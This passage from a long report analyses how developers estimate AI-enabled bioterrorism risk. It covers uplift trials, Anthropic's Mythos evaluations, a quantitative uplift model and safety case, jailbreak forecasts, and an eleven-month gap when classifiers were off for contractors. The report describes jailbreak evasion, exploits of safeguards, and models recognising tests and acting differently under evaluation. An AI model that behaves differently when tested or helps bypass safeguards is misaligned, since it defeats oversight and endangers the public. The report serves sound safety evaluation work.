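Anthropic also formed five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and an expert in using AI models, and asked them to plan a catastrophic biological attack. These teams are closer than a lone student to the expert-backed team in Anthropic's threat model. They reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps. All five teams had access to the model, so there was no control group, and the reported uplift is the teams' own opinion of how much the model helped.

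#### A harmless stand-in for weapons work

The result that worried Anthropic most came from an exercise about protecting crops. Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way to make rice resistant to an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

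Anthropic used a defensive problem because it requires skills that overlap with those for designing a new weapon, and people can work on it openly. If Mythos 5 can replace a specialist in rice disease, it might also replace the rare specialist whom a weapons team needs. That concern was the reason for CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons. The exercise is a limited test of this because all six teams had Mythos 5. The specialists had no visible advantage, but nobody measured how large their advantage would have been without the model.

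Six teams is also a very small sample. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. Researchers would need many more teams to tell whether the model had removed the specialists' advantage or only reduced it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also restricted public access to the model's most advanced biology capabilities.

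### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic repeated the rice exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 with two specialist and three non-specialist teams. The specialists did slightly better this time, but graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the non-specialists'. The best non-specialist team also beat one specialist team on every measure. The two exercises suggest that specialists keep at most a small advantage. The specialists noticed details the model had not pointed out, such as a trade-off that arises when several resistance genes act on connected pathways.

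Anthropic also asked experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight that only a world-leading expert could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it 0. With only three chemists, we can't tell whether the third had an unusually hard problem, used the model badly or rated more harshly.

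Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, mainly because the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic kept the extra restrictions it had introduced for Mythos 5.

Independent reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticised how Anthropic reached its decision. They pointed out that the conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. They wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts and develop new automated tests, since there may be less time for slow human studies as models improve faster.

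The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had underestimated the model. In this test, people and models analyse data on RNA sequences and design better ones. People had two or three hours, while the model had about $50 worth of computing. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. The criticism is fair because models often do better on hard problems with more computing power. But a larger computing allowance probably would not have changed the decision, because Mythos 5.1 already scored above the 90th percentile of human participants at predicting how the sequences would perform, and Anthropic's case rests on weaknesses in judgement and originality that the test does not measure.

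The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, though it had let outside organisations examine the model for some other risks. The reviewers themselves could use only what Anthropic had published. Their agreement shows that the conclusion follows from the published evidence, but they could not check whether the ratings were accurate or whether Anthropic had left out anything important.

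#### When developers skip the trial

None of the human tests Anthropic described for Mythos 5.1 compared people who used the model with people who didn't. Anthropic says it may leave out uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. It had already reused Opus 4's planning results in its February report on the more capable Opus 4.6, without running the trial again. Once a developer has accepted that a model needs strong safeguards, another trial would only confirm that decision.

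OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three versions of GPT-5.6 as highly capable in biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the most powerful version scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly twice the score of novices with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study. This score is for the model by itself, so it doesn't show how much of that ability a novice could use.

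Skipping trials is reasonable when choosing safeguards, but it makes risk harder to estimate. A developer might know that a model passed the threshold without knowing whether it raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points or twenty. If the larger figure were right, the safeguards would have to prevent ten times as much added risk.

### From volunteers to attackers

Even a large and careful trial measures uplift only for the people who took part. Active Site's participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, and they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but few had a strong personal reason to care whether their experiments worked. The rules also barred them from studying the tasks at home. An attacker with a strong motive might practise every day and do better than the participants, with or without a model.

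Extra motivation could make uplift larger or smaller. A determined person without AI might eventually find everything they need on the internet, so a model would only save them time. Or the same person might get stuck on a problem that no website explains and need the model to solve it. An eight-week trial can't distinguish these cases. In Active Site's trial, the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, which could mean more successes by a deadline but make no difference to someone who has a year.

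The participants also had an easier job than an attacker would. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, whereas an attacker would have to buy everything without attracting attention and connect the steps. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone. Making a harmless virus is also simpler than making many dangerous ones. These differences would lower an attacker's chance of success, but a model might help with some of the missing steps, so a trial without them could also miss part of the uplift.

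Skill in using AI is another difference. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, but some people in the AI group hardly used the models. Those who used them more were not clearly better at growing cells, so making people use AI more might not help. Attackers who are good at getting useful answers could still gain more than the average volunteer, and they may be the most likely to rely on a model. Putting AI experts on teams, as Anthropic did, is a sensible way to test for this.

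The control group may not represent an attacker's real alternatives, which often include other AI models. If the control group has only internet access, the study measures what AI as a whole adds. To measure the added risk from one new model, the control group would need access to the best models that attackers can already get, and the measured uplift would probably be smaller.

Results also arrive late. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 followed within months. The researchers say their findings may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. A developer can use them as a starting point, but any adjustment for newer models will be a guess until someone repeats the trial with them.

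Trials of computer attacks are much rarer than trials in biology, though they could be more realistic, because volunteers can break into an isolated copy of a company's network without hurting anyone, and a computer can check whether they succeeded. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI system to attempt challenges from a national competition. With one participant and no control group, the study can't separate the model's help from the student's own ability. It helps show how a beginner works with such a system, but a developer would still need a controlled trial to estimate uplift for cybercrime.

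## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

By this stage a developer may know how long its testers took to get past the safeguards and how much the model helps a novice. It can't tell from either result alone whether the model is safe enough to release. Safeguards that take an attacker 200 hours to get past would deter someone with a free weekend but not someone with a free year. Clymer and colleagues therefore combine the two results in an uplift model to estimate the extra harm per year from deploying the AI model. The uplift model also takes account of how many people will attempt misuse, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do.

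### The uplift model step by step

An attacker's chance of success grows with the time they put in. An unsafeguarded model speeds up their progress, and safeguards slow it down again, because the attacker has to spend time getting requests answered. Everyone gives up eventually, so slower progress means fewer successes. The calculation needs seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
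| a | Attempts per year | Experts |
| D | Average damage from a successful attempt | Experts |
| f(t) | How attackers are spread by the time they will invest | Experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the model | Experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unsafeguarded model | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Requests an attacker makes per day with the unsafeguarded model | Experts, using capability tests |
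| E(r) | Time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red team |

The red team supplies only E(r), and even there the developer has to extend the curve beyond the number of requests that testers got answered. Uplift studies can help with p_none and p_pre. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Estimate the risk without the model: R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt. The integral is the average chance of success, counting each length of attempt according to the share of attackers who last that long.
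2. Slow down the unsafeguarded model's curve to allow for evasion: p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).
3. Estimate the risk with the safeguarded model: R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt.
4. Subtract to find the added risk: U = R_post − R_none.

Step 2 uses the red-team result. Suppose an attacker makes three requests a day, so a month's work takes 90 requests. If getting those requests past the safeguards adds three months, the attacker needs four months to do what would take one month with the unsafeguarded model.

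The paper's formula for risk without the model uses p_pre, but its definitions require p_none. With the misprint, any safeguarded model would appear to add no risk, because safeguards can only slow an attacker down.

### A worked example

Suppose that 60% of attackers quit after one month, 30% after three months and 10% after a year. The table gives invented chances of success for each group, first without the model, then with the unsafeguarded model, and then with safeguards that are slow or quick to evade:

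| Attacker quits after | Share of attackers | No model | Unsafeguarded model | Evasion takes three times as long as the work | Evasion takes as long as the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 8% | 2% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.13% | 1.70% | 0.38% | 0.79% |
| Added by the model | | | 1.57 points | 0.25 points | 0.66 points |

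If evading the safeguards takes testers three times as long as the work itself, an attacker who keeps trying for a year gets only three months of work done. Their chance of success is therefore 2%, the same as for someone who spends three months with the unsafeguarded model. Across all attackers, the safeguards cut the added chance of success per attempt from 1.57 to 0.25 percentage points.

Suppose real attackers need only a third of the testers' evasion time, perhaps because somebody has posted a jailbreak. The added chance is then 0.66 points, 2.6 times the developer's estimate of 0.25. The estimate is less sensitive to how long attackers persist. If 20% of them kept trying for a year and only 50% quit after a month, the original estimate would rise to 0.34 points.

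If there were ten attempts a year and each success killed 10,000 people, the developer would estimate that its model adds 250 deaths a year, when the true figure is 660. If its threshold were 500 deaths a year, it would release the model by mistake.

The developer can also use the uplift model in reverse to decide how good its safeguards need to be, which is the question the AI Security Institute raised about thresholds. If the developer joins the points on the success curve with straight lines, it finds that evasion has to take about one and a half times as long as the work to keep the added deaths below 500. The testers' result is twice that, which would be a comfortable margin if attackers were 50% faster than the testers, but not if they were three times as fast.

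Replacing the testers' different times with their average can also understate the risk. Suppose evasion takes half of the attackers as long as the work itself, and the other half five times as long. The average is still three times, but the added chance of success is about 0.38 points instead of 0.25, because the quick attackers gain more than the slow ones lose. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by treating E(r) as a range of possible times.

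### Which way the six assumptions err

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of the uplift model's six assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all six conservative. This takes some care, because most of the assumptions would otherwise make the estimated risk too low.

The uplift model counts only attempts that last at least two weeks, so its estimate would leave out anyone who could cause large-scale harm in less time.

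It also assumes a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year. The estimate will be too low if the AI model leads more people to try, and entering more attempts only partly corrects this. In the example, doubling the attempts raises the added risk from 0.25 to 0.50 points for each original attempt. If the AI model itself causes the doubling, the correct figure is 0.63 points (2 × 0.38 − 0.13), because the newcomers would not otherwise have tried.

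Assuming that attempts are independent leaves out the chance that a shared jailbreak leads to several successes at once, though it doesn't bias the estimate of expected harm.

Another assumption is that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attack takes. If it also helped attackers choose a more destructive weapon, D would rise and the estimate would be too low. If it helped defenders too, for example by finding and fixing software flaws, the estimate might be too high.

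The uplift model assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Real attackers would probably ask for help only where it was most useful or easiest to get, so the estimate would again be too low. Letting testers tackle the requests in any order partly corrects for this. The equations also don't allow attackers to stop using the AI model when it becomes a waste of time. If evasion took nine times as long as the work, someone who lasted a year would get 1.2 months of work done and have a less than 0.9% chance of success, compared with 1% without the AI model. A developer should use whichever chance is higher. Otherwise, excellent safeguards will appear to make attackers worse off than if the AI model did not exist.

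The last assumption is that attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting this number at an upper bound. A high number is cautious when testing patches, because it lets an attacker get more answers before each patch arrives. In step 2 of the calculation, however, it lowers the estimated risk. Suppose it takes an attacker a day to get each request past the safeguards. An attacker who needs three answers for a day's work spends three days on evasion, while one who needs a single answer spends one. If the developer assumes three answers when attackers need only one, it will estimate an added chance of 0.25 points instead of 0.66.

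### The safety case and its reliance on experts

The estimate is one part of a longer argument that the model is safe to deploy. The list below follows Clymer and colleagues' safety case, with the evidence for each claim in brackets. Claims supported only by expert opinion are in bold.

- The model does not add more than the threshold level of risk of a given kind.
  - It can add that much risk only by helping novices along one chosen route (experts' reading of capability tests).
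  - With safeguards and policies in place, it will not exceed the threshold along that route.
    - The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month (written policies).
    - The red-team test is conservative.
      - **The requests represent what attackers would ask (expert opinion alone).**
      - The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones (a comparison of the two, plus expert opinion on how many answers a novice can use per day).
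      - The testers are at least as capable, well equipped and motivated as novices (hiring and pay records).
      - The model behaves the same way in tests as in real use (arguments that hidden misbehaviour is unlikely).
    - The time added for account bans is conservative (a separate test, plus expert adjustment for illegal methods).
    - **The uplift model's six assumptions are conservative (expert opinion alone).**
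    - **The experts' inputs to the uplift model are conservative (expert opinion alone).**
    - **The simulation of a sudden safeguard failure is conservative (expert opinion alone).**
    - The estimated risk for the next month is below the threshold (the calculation).
  - The safeguards will stay in place (written policies, and the lack of anyone able and motivated to remove them).

The claim about the experts' inputs applies to six of the seven numbers in the uplift model. A developer could run an excellent red-team exercise and still get the wrong risk estimate because an expert misjudged how many people will try.

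The evidence that the model behaves normally in tests is also dated. In May 2025 Clymer and colleagues argued that AI models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now recognise tests more often. A model that recognises a test might refuse red teamers more firmly than it refuses the public, and the time red teamers take to evade its safeguards would then overestimate the time real adversaries need.

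The list contains twelve claims that each need their own support. A developer who was 95% sure of each claim, with independent reasons for doubting each one, would be only 54% sure that all twelve were true (0.95^12). One false claim need not push the risk over the threshold if the other estimates are cautious enough. But the developer has to work out how much margin those estimates leave, and the safety case alone does not show this.

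### A sudden universal jailbreak

A risk estimate made before release can suddenly become wrong if someone posts a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by drawing random start dates for attackers' attempts and choosing a day when the safeguards stop working. From that day on, every attacker keeps their existing progress and continues as fast as they would with the unsafeguarded model.

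In the worked example, someone four months into an attempt has done one month's work and has a 0.5% chance of success. Two months after the jailbreak, they have done three months' work and their chance is 2%, compared with 0.9% if the safeguards had held. The paper's pseudo-code appears to count the first month's progress twice, which would raise the estimate to 2.5%, an error on the side of caution.

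When Clymer and colleagues averaged many runs of the simulation with example settings, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak. Their imaginary developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. The three months depends on the example settings, and Clymer and colleagues chose the one month arbitrarily, so neither period comes from a measurement.

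The simulation also treats a jailbroken model as equal to an unsafeguarded one, which is cautious because jailbreaks often make answers worse. It assumes that a jailbreak does not attract new attackers, which is less cautious because news of one might prompt people to start. Finally, it assumes that an attacker's future progress depends only on their current chance of success and the model they are using. Someone who has spent four months struggling with the safeguards may have learned practical skills and so progress faster than the simulation assumes.

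If the developer's month begins only when it learns of the jailbreak, the developer has two months to discover it. That may be long enough if the jailbreak is posted on a public forum, but a small group could keep one secret for much longer.

The argument fails when attackers can cause harm within days. Someone who can write and launch malicious software in an evening will finish before the developer responds, and perhaps before it learns of the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future research. For these threats, a developer would have to argue that a universal jailbreak is very unlikely in the first place, which is much harder because expert testers often find one.

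Restricting access does not take back answers that attackers have already saved, even if their projects are slow. The uplift model avoids this problem only by assuming that nobody benefits from extra requests in a day.

### GovAI's estimate for bioterrorism

Clymer and colleagues show how to do the calculation but do not supply real numbers for a particular threat. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, attempts this for GovAI. He asks what it would mean for public safety if a trial found that an AI system enabled many more science graduates to make a virus. His threat is a "lone wolf" (up to five people acting without a terrorist organisation or state) who causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies six numbers:

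expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- **A** is the number of people with a given education and enough money.
- **L** is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- **O** is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police.
- **R** is the share who would try in a given year.
- **E** is the chance that a release starts an epidemic.
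- **D** is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimates A, L, O and R separately for people with laboratory doctorates in biology, people with science degrees and everyone else, but uses the same E and D for all three groups. His main scenario assumes that AI helps an extra 10% of science graduates make an influenza virus within three months and helps them produce satisfactory plans for an attack. He raises L for science graduates from 1% to 11% and doubles it for people with doctorates, from 20% to 40%. He also doubles the rate at which science graduates try, since better odds might tempt more of them.

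| | Without AI help | With AI help, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make and use a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The brackets give 90% ranges. The ranges with and without AI overlap, but this is no reason to doubt that AI raises the risk in this scenario, because much of the uncertainty is about things that affect both estimates equally, such as how deadly an epidemic would be.

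#### How persistence affects the result

To estimate L, Righetti had to work out how long attackers would keep trying. He used case studies of terrorist plots and a survey of experts, and checked the results against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. His rough rule is that the number of people still trying halves each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about 32% reach three months, 16% reach six and 8% reach a year.

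He combined this with survey estimates of success over time. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Few people last a year, so the overall success rate is roughly 1%, and people who persist for at least a year account for 63% of the successes. This is the same calculation as the integral in the uplift model. It implies that AI could greatly increase the number of successful novices only if it helped people who quit after three to six months.

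The halving rule also gives a quick way to judge safeguards. If evasion makes every stage of a project take four times as long, about a quarter as many attackers will reach any given stage. The worked example used different figures for persistence and showed a similar fall, from 1.70% to 0.38%.

#### Strong and weak evidence

Righetti considers his evidence strongest for the number of people with the right education and for the severity of epidemics, where he can use official statistics and historical data. It is weakest for how many people would try and whether a known virus would spread. Public records may miss most attempts. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

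Changing one input at a time can also greatly understate the risk. Raising only science graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, gives fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. Raising only the share who try, to one per million, gives fewer than 33,000. Raising both gives more than 100,000, because the inputs multiply. An uplift study can measure the change in skill, but no laboratory trial can show whether more people would try if the methods were easier.

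Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI help, a little lower than Righetti's. The reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning and may have anchored on his numbers, so this agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap.

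Righetti concludes that the added 12,000 deaths a year, or about $100 billion at a standard US government value per life, would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework. But OpenAI's definition concerns the size of a harm, not its yearly average. An epidemic that killed millions would meet the definition however unlikely it was, so we can't use the definition to decide how much probability is acceptable.

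### How accurate the experts have been

Active Site's laboratory trial offered a rare chance to check expert judgement against a result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before the results were known. In the trial, 6.6% of novices with only the internet succeeded at the three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models. The median superforecaster had predicted 8% without AI and 16% with it, and the median virologist 30% and 40%. The virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, were the least accurate, though the groups were too small to rule out chance.

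Experts have overestimated how much AI models help beginners at a laboratory bench, but they have underestimated how well the models do on tests by themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought that no model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Because experts have erred in both directions, a developer can't correct its experts' estimates by adjusting them all the same way.

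Experts also differ on how much the risk grows when people become more skilled. Parry and colleagues asked participants to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. This fivefold increase in success raised the median forecast of a large outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.7%. In Righetti's scenario, an elevenfold increase in the number of capable people makes an epidemic seven times as likely.

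Parry and colleagues' participants were forecasting all outbreaks that people cause, including laboratory accidents, which don't become more likely when novices have better instructions. This may explain part of the difference between the studies. If accidents made up half of the 0.3%, the chance of a deliberate outbreak would rise from 0.15% to 0.55%, nearly fourfold.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 46 experts about protective measures. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. This suggests the experts think most of the added risk is preventable. But a developer can't credit its own safeguards with the whole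 reduction, because the question combined them with DNA screening.

### Are rough numbers better than none?

The top of Righetti's range for the chance of an epidemic with AI help is nearly 90 times the bottom. Critics can reasonably ask what a developer gains from such an uncertain estimate.

The argument for making these estimates anyway is that developers already judge the same quantities informally. A developer that releases a model because its safeguards "significantly reduce risk" has made assumptions about how many attackers there are and how long they persist, but nobody else can check those assumptions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for making them explicit, from defining a scenario to adding up the harm. It also points out that a capability may pose little risk alone but much more when combined with another, which a developer could miss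 by testing each one separately.

*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the same project, compares AI with nuclear power. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulator withdrew part of its support in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. The Three Mile Island accident that year began with such an event. Regulators later set numerical limits, such as less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

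The project applied its method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one, it multiplied the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage from a success. Experts estimated how each stage of an attack would change if the attacker had an AI model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also tests replacing the human experts with AI models. This would make the method cheaper, but developers would then be relying on one AI system to judge the danger of another.

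In the discussion below the post, a commenter named Fabien doubts that multiplying estimates for each stage is better than asking experts directly how much damage they expect. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. A model with a fixed number of attacks leaves out both effects, and either could change the answer more than any refinement of the individual stages. He also argues that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree about every stage but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the stages, and the final figure doesn't show that disagreement.

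The post replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked about the total may be imagining different scenarios. Breaking the risk into parts also shows a developer where to intervene. The post accepts that treating the inputs as independent and unchanging is a serious limitation, and it does not test which approach gives better totals. It expresses the hope of using both. Using both seems right to me, because a large gap between the experts' direct estimate and the calculated one would suggest that the calculation had left out something important.

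*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues more generally that human extinction from AI is so unlike any past event that no estimate of its probability is justified well enough for policymakers to use. The argument is weaker against estimates of misuse by novices, which can draw on evidence from terrorist plots, natural epidemics and laboratory trials. It still applies to estimates of how many people would attempt a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out.

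Calculations also cover only the harms somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the main limitation of current risk analysis and propose that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios before assigning numbers.

Clymer and colleagues call their own uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They think it is still more useful than having no model, but warn against handling the uncertainty by making every input conservative. If a developer doubles each of five inputs that multiply together, its risk estimate will be 32 times too high. It might withdraw a useful AI model unnecessarily, and people would take its next warning less seriously. Giving a range for each input, as Righetti does, avoids this, though the developer still has to decide how much of the resulting range of risk estimates must fall below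 its threshold.

Rough numbers are most useful for comparing safeguards, because the most uncertain inputs cancel out. In the worked example, the safeguards remove 84% of the added risk if evasion takes three times as long as the work, and 58% if it takes as long as the work. Both percentages stay the same whether there is one attempt a year or a hundred, and whether a success kills a thousand people or a million. A developer can therefore use the uplift model to choose between two classifiers without knowing how many attackers exist, but would need to know this to claim that the remaining risk is below 500 deaths a year.

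## Checking the estimate against deployment and real misuse

A developer can't check such an estimate by waiting to see whether a deadly attack occurs. In the worked example with ten attempts a year, the developer expects about 0.04 successful attacks a year. If real attackers evade the safeguards three times as fast as the testers did, the true figure is about 0.08. The chance of five years without a successful attack is 83% in the first case and 67% in the second, so five such years would hardly help the developer tell which figure is right.

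Other parts of the estimate are easier to check. A developer can find out whether its safeguards were switched on, how often jailbreaks became public, and how the people it catches misusing the model got their answers.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, which the developer supports mainly with written policies. At Anthropic, that claim was false for the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, because the biological classifiers did not run there from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access to these platforms, and most of them could ask the models whatever they liked.

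The Next Web reports that the cause was a flag Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic received no record of the requests the classifiers would have stopped.

The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper allows itself one month to correct a dangerous deployment, whereas Anthropic took eleven months to correct its mistake. However, the mistake affected only the contractors, so attackers outside that group would still have faced the classifiers.

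After finding the mistake, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered work with both peaceful and harmful uses.

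The red-teaming conversations are the weak point in this review. Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's questions would have looked like part of the job. If ten of the 378 conversations had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 43% chance of missing all ten.

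Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Their length is only mildly reassuring, because contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each and someone could have spread a long project over many short conversations. A better reason is that very few people want to build a biological weapon. Even if one person in a million tried each year, a rate Righetti used to test his estimate, a random group of 50,000 people would contain 0.05 would-be attackers on average. Someone who took the job to exploit the gap would also have had to know or guess that the filters were off.

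Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also thinks it now has more reason to suspect other gaps it doesn't know about. Mowshowitz agrees that such unknown gaps are the main worry. If someone told him they had beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had bypassed them without needing a jailbreak. A red team that attacks only the classifiers can't measure how likely such a bypass is.

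In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a separate flaw in the same platforms to get an API key, the code that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

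Anthropic tested for missing classifiers by regularly sending the same prompts to its own service and to the versions of Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and checking that the classifiers blocked the same content on all three. It did not test the contractors' platforms this way because it had not thought of them as a source of risk. A developer can avoid this gap by listing every way that anyone, including its own staff and suppliers, can reach a model, and sending test prompts through each one.

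Even where the classifiers are running, they may no longer be the ones that the red team attacked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier after the model's launch to block far fewer harmless questions. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful content. That check is useful, but it doesn't measure how long a skilled person would now need to find a jailbreak.

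### Users who are exempt on purpose

Some people need answers that the classifiers block. A vaccine developer, for example, may have to ask detailed questions about dangerous viruses. Anthropic lets such users apply for an exemption and vets them manually. The contractors' accidental exemption was about five times as large as the largest Anthropic had approved for a commercial customer, the life sciences company with up to 10,000 exempt users.

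Anthropic does not require classifiers for the version of Claude it offers on secure US government networks. Only people with a Secret or Top Secret clearance can use this version, but millions of people hold one, and Anthropic is willing to serve as many authorised users as it has capacity for.

An exempt user doesn't have to evade the safeguards, so protection depends entirely on the vetting and on the security of the user's account. The bug bounty tests neither. In November 2025 Anthropic stopped exempting large organisations as a whole and began exempting only those employees who could show they needed it, which limits the number of accounts worth stealing. Anthropic also added a check on whether an organisation's work could substantially increase the risk of harm.

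Anthropic expects to grant more exemptions over time, so a developer that calculates risk from its red team's evasion times should add a separate estimate for exempt users. In the worked example, an exempt account would add 1.57 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, compared with 0.25 points for an attacker who has to evade the safeguards. If an attacker had a 2% chance of getting an exempt account, the average increase would be only slightly higher, at about 0.28 points. If that chance were 20%, the average increase would be 0.51 points, and exempt accounts would contribute more to it than jailbreaks.

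### A jailbreak forecast and its outcome

Few developers have published a prediction about their safeguards that anyone could later check. Anthropic published one in May 2025, forecasting that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on at most 10–20% of days. As of February 2026, it did not know of any day on which one had been available.

The forecast was only an upper limit, so a result of zero days was always going to count as a success. The outcome still provides some evidence. Suppose that public jailbreaks appeared at random and that each one worked for two weeks. If they were available on one day in ten, about two would have appeared in those nine months, and the chance of seeing none would have been 14%. If they were available on one day in five, the chance would have been 2%.

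Two things weaken this evidence. First, Anthropic may not notice every public jailbreak. If it noticed only half, the chance that it would know of none would be 38% at one day in ten and 14% at one day in five. Second, jailbreaks may work for longer than two weeks. If each lasted two months, fewer jailbreaks would account for the same number of days, and the chance of seeing none at one day in ten would be 63% even if Anthropic noticed them all.

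The second problem is a real possibility, because Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that bounty participants and outside testers reported privately. As of February, it had fixed all but the most recent. It might fix a public jailbreak faster, since it considers how widely known a jailbreak is when deciding how to respond, but there has been no public jailbreak to test this.

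Anthropic also defines "publicly known" narrowly. It counts a jailbreak as public if someone can easily find it by searching the internet for a word like "jailbreak". One that circulated in a private group of a thousand people would not count, even though all of them could use it.

Periods without classifiers are harder to fit into the forecast. Anthropic said in February that if its output classifiers failed and the models answered harmful questions, it would treat this as similar to a universal jailbreak being available, only worse. It expected such failures to be rare. By that standard, the contractors had something worse than a universal jailbreak every day of the same nine months. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the public had no access to those platforms, but it means a developer could fully meet its jailbreak forecast even if tens of thousands of people didn't need a jailbreak.

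The later evidence about private jailbreaks is less reassuring. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and he doubts that even the institute is close to the limit. In February, Anthropic had argued that an attacker would struggle to find a private jailbreak because extensive red teaming had found only a limited number. If one government team can find many that the bounty's hundred or so monthly participants miss, red teaming found few more because of the participants' limits than because few jailbreaks exist.

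A better forecast would state how likely the developer is to notice a jailbreak, and would include private jailbreaks and periods when the classifiers are off. It would also give a lower limit, so that a developer that predicted 10 to 40 days a year and saw none would have to ask whether its safeguards were better than expected or its searches were worse than expected at finding jailbreaks.

### Five cases from biology

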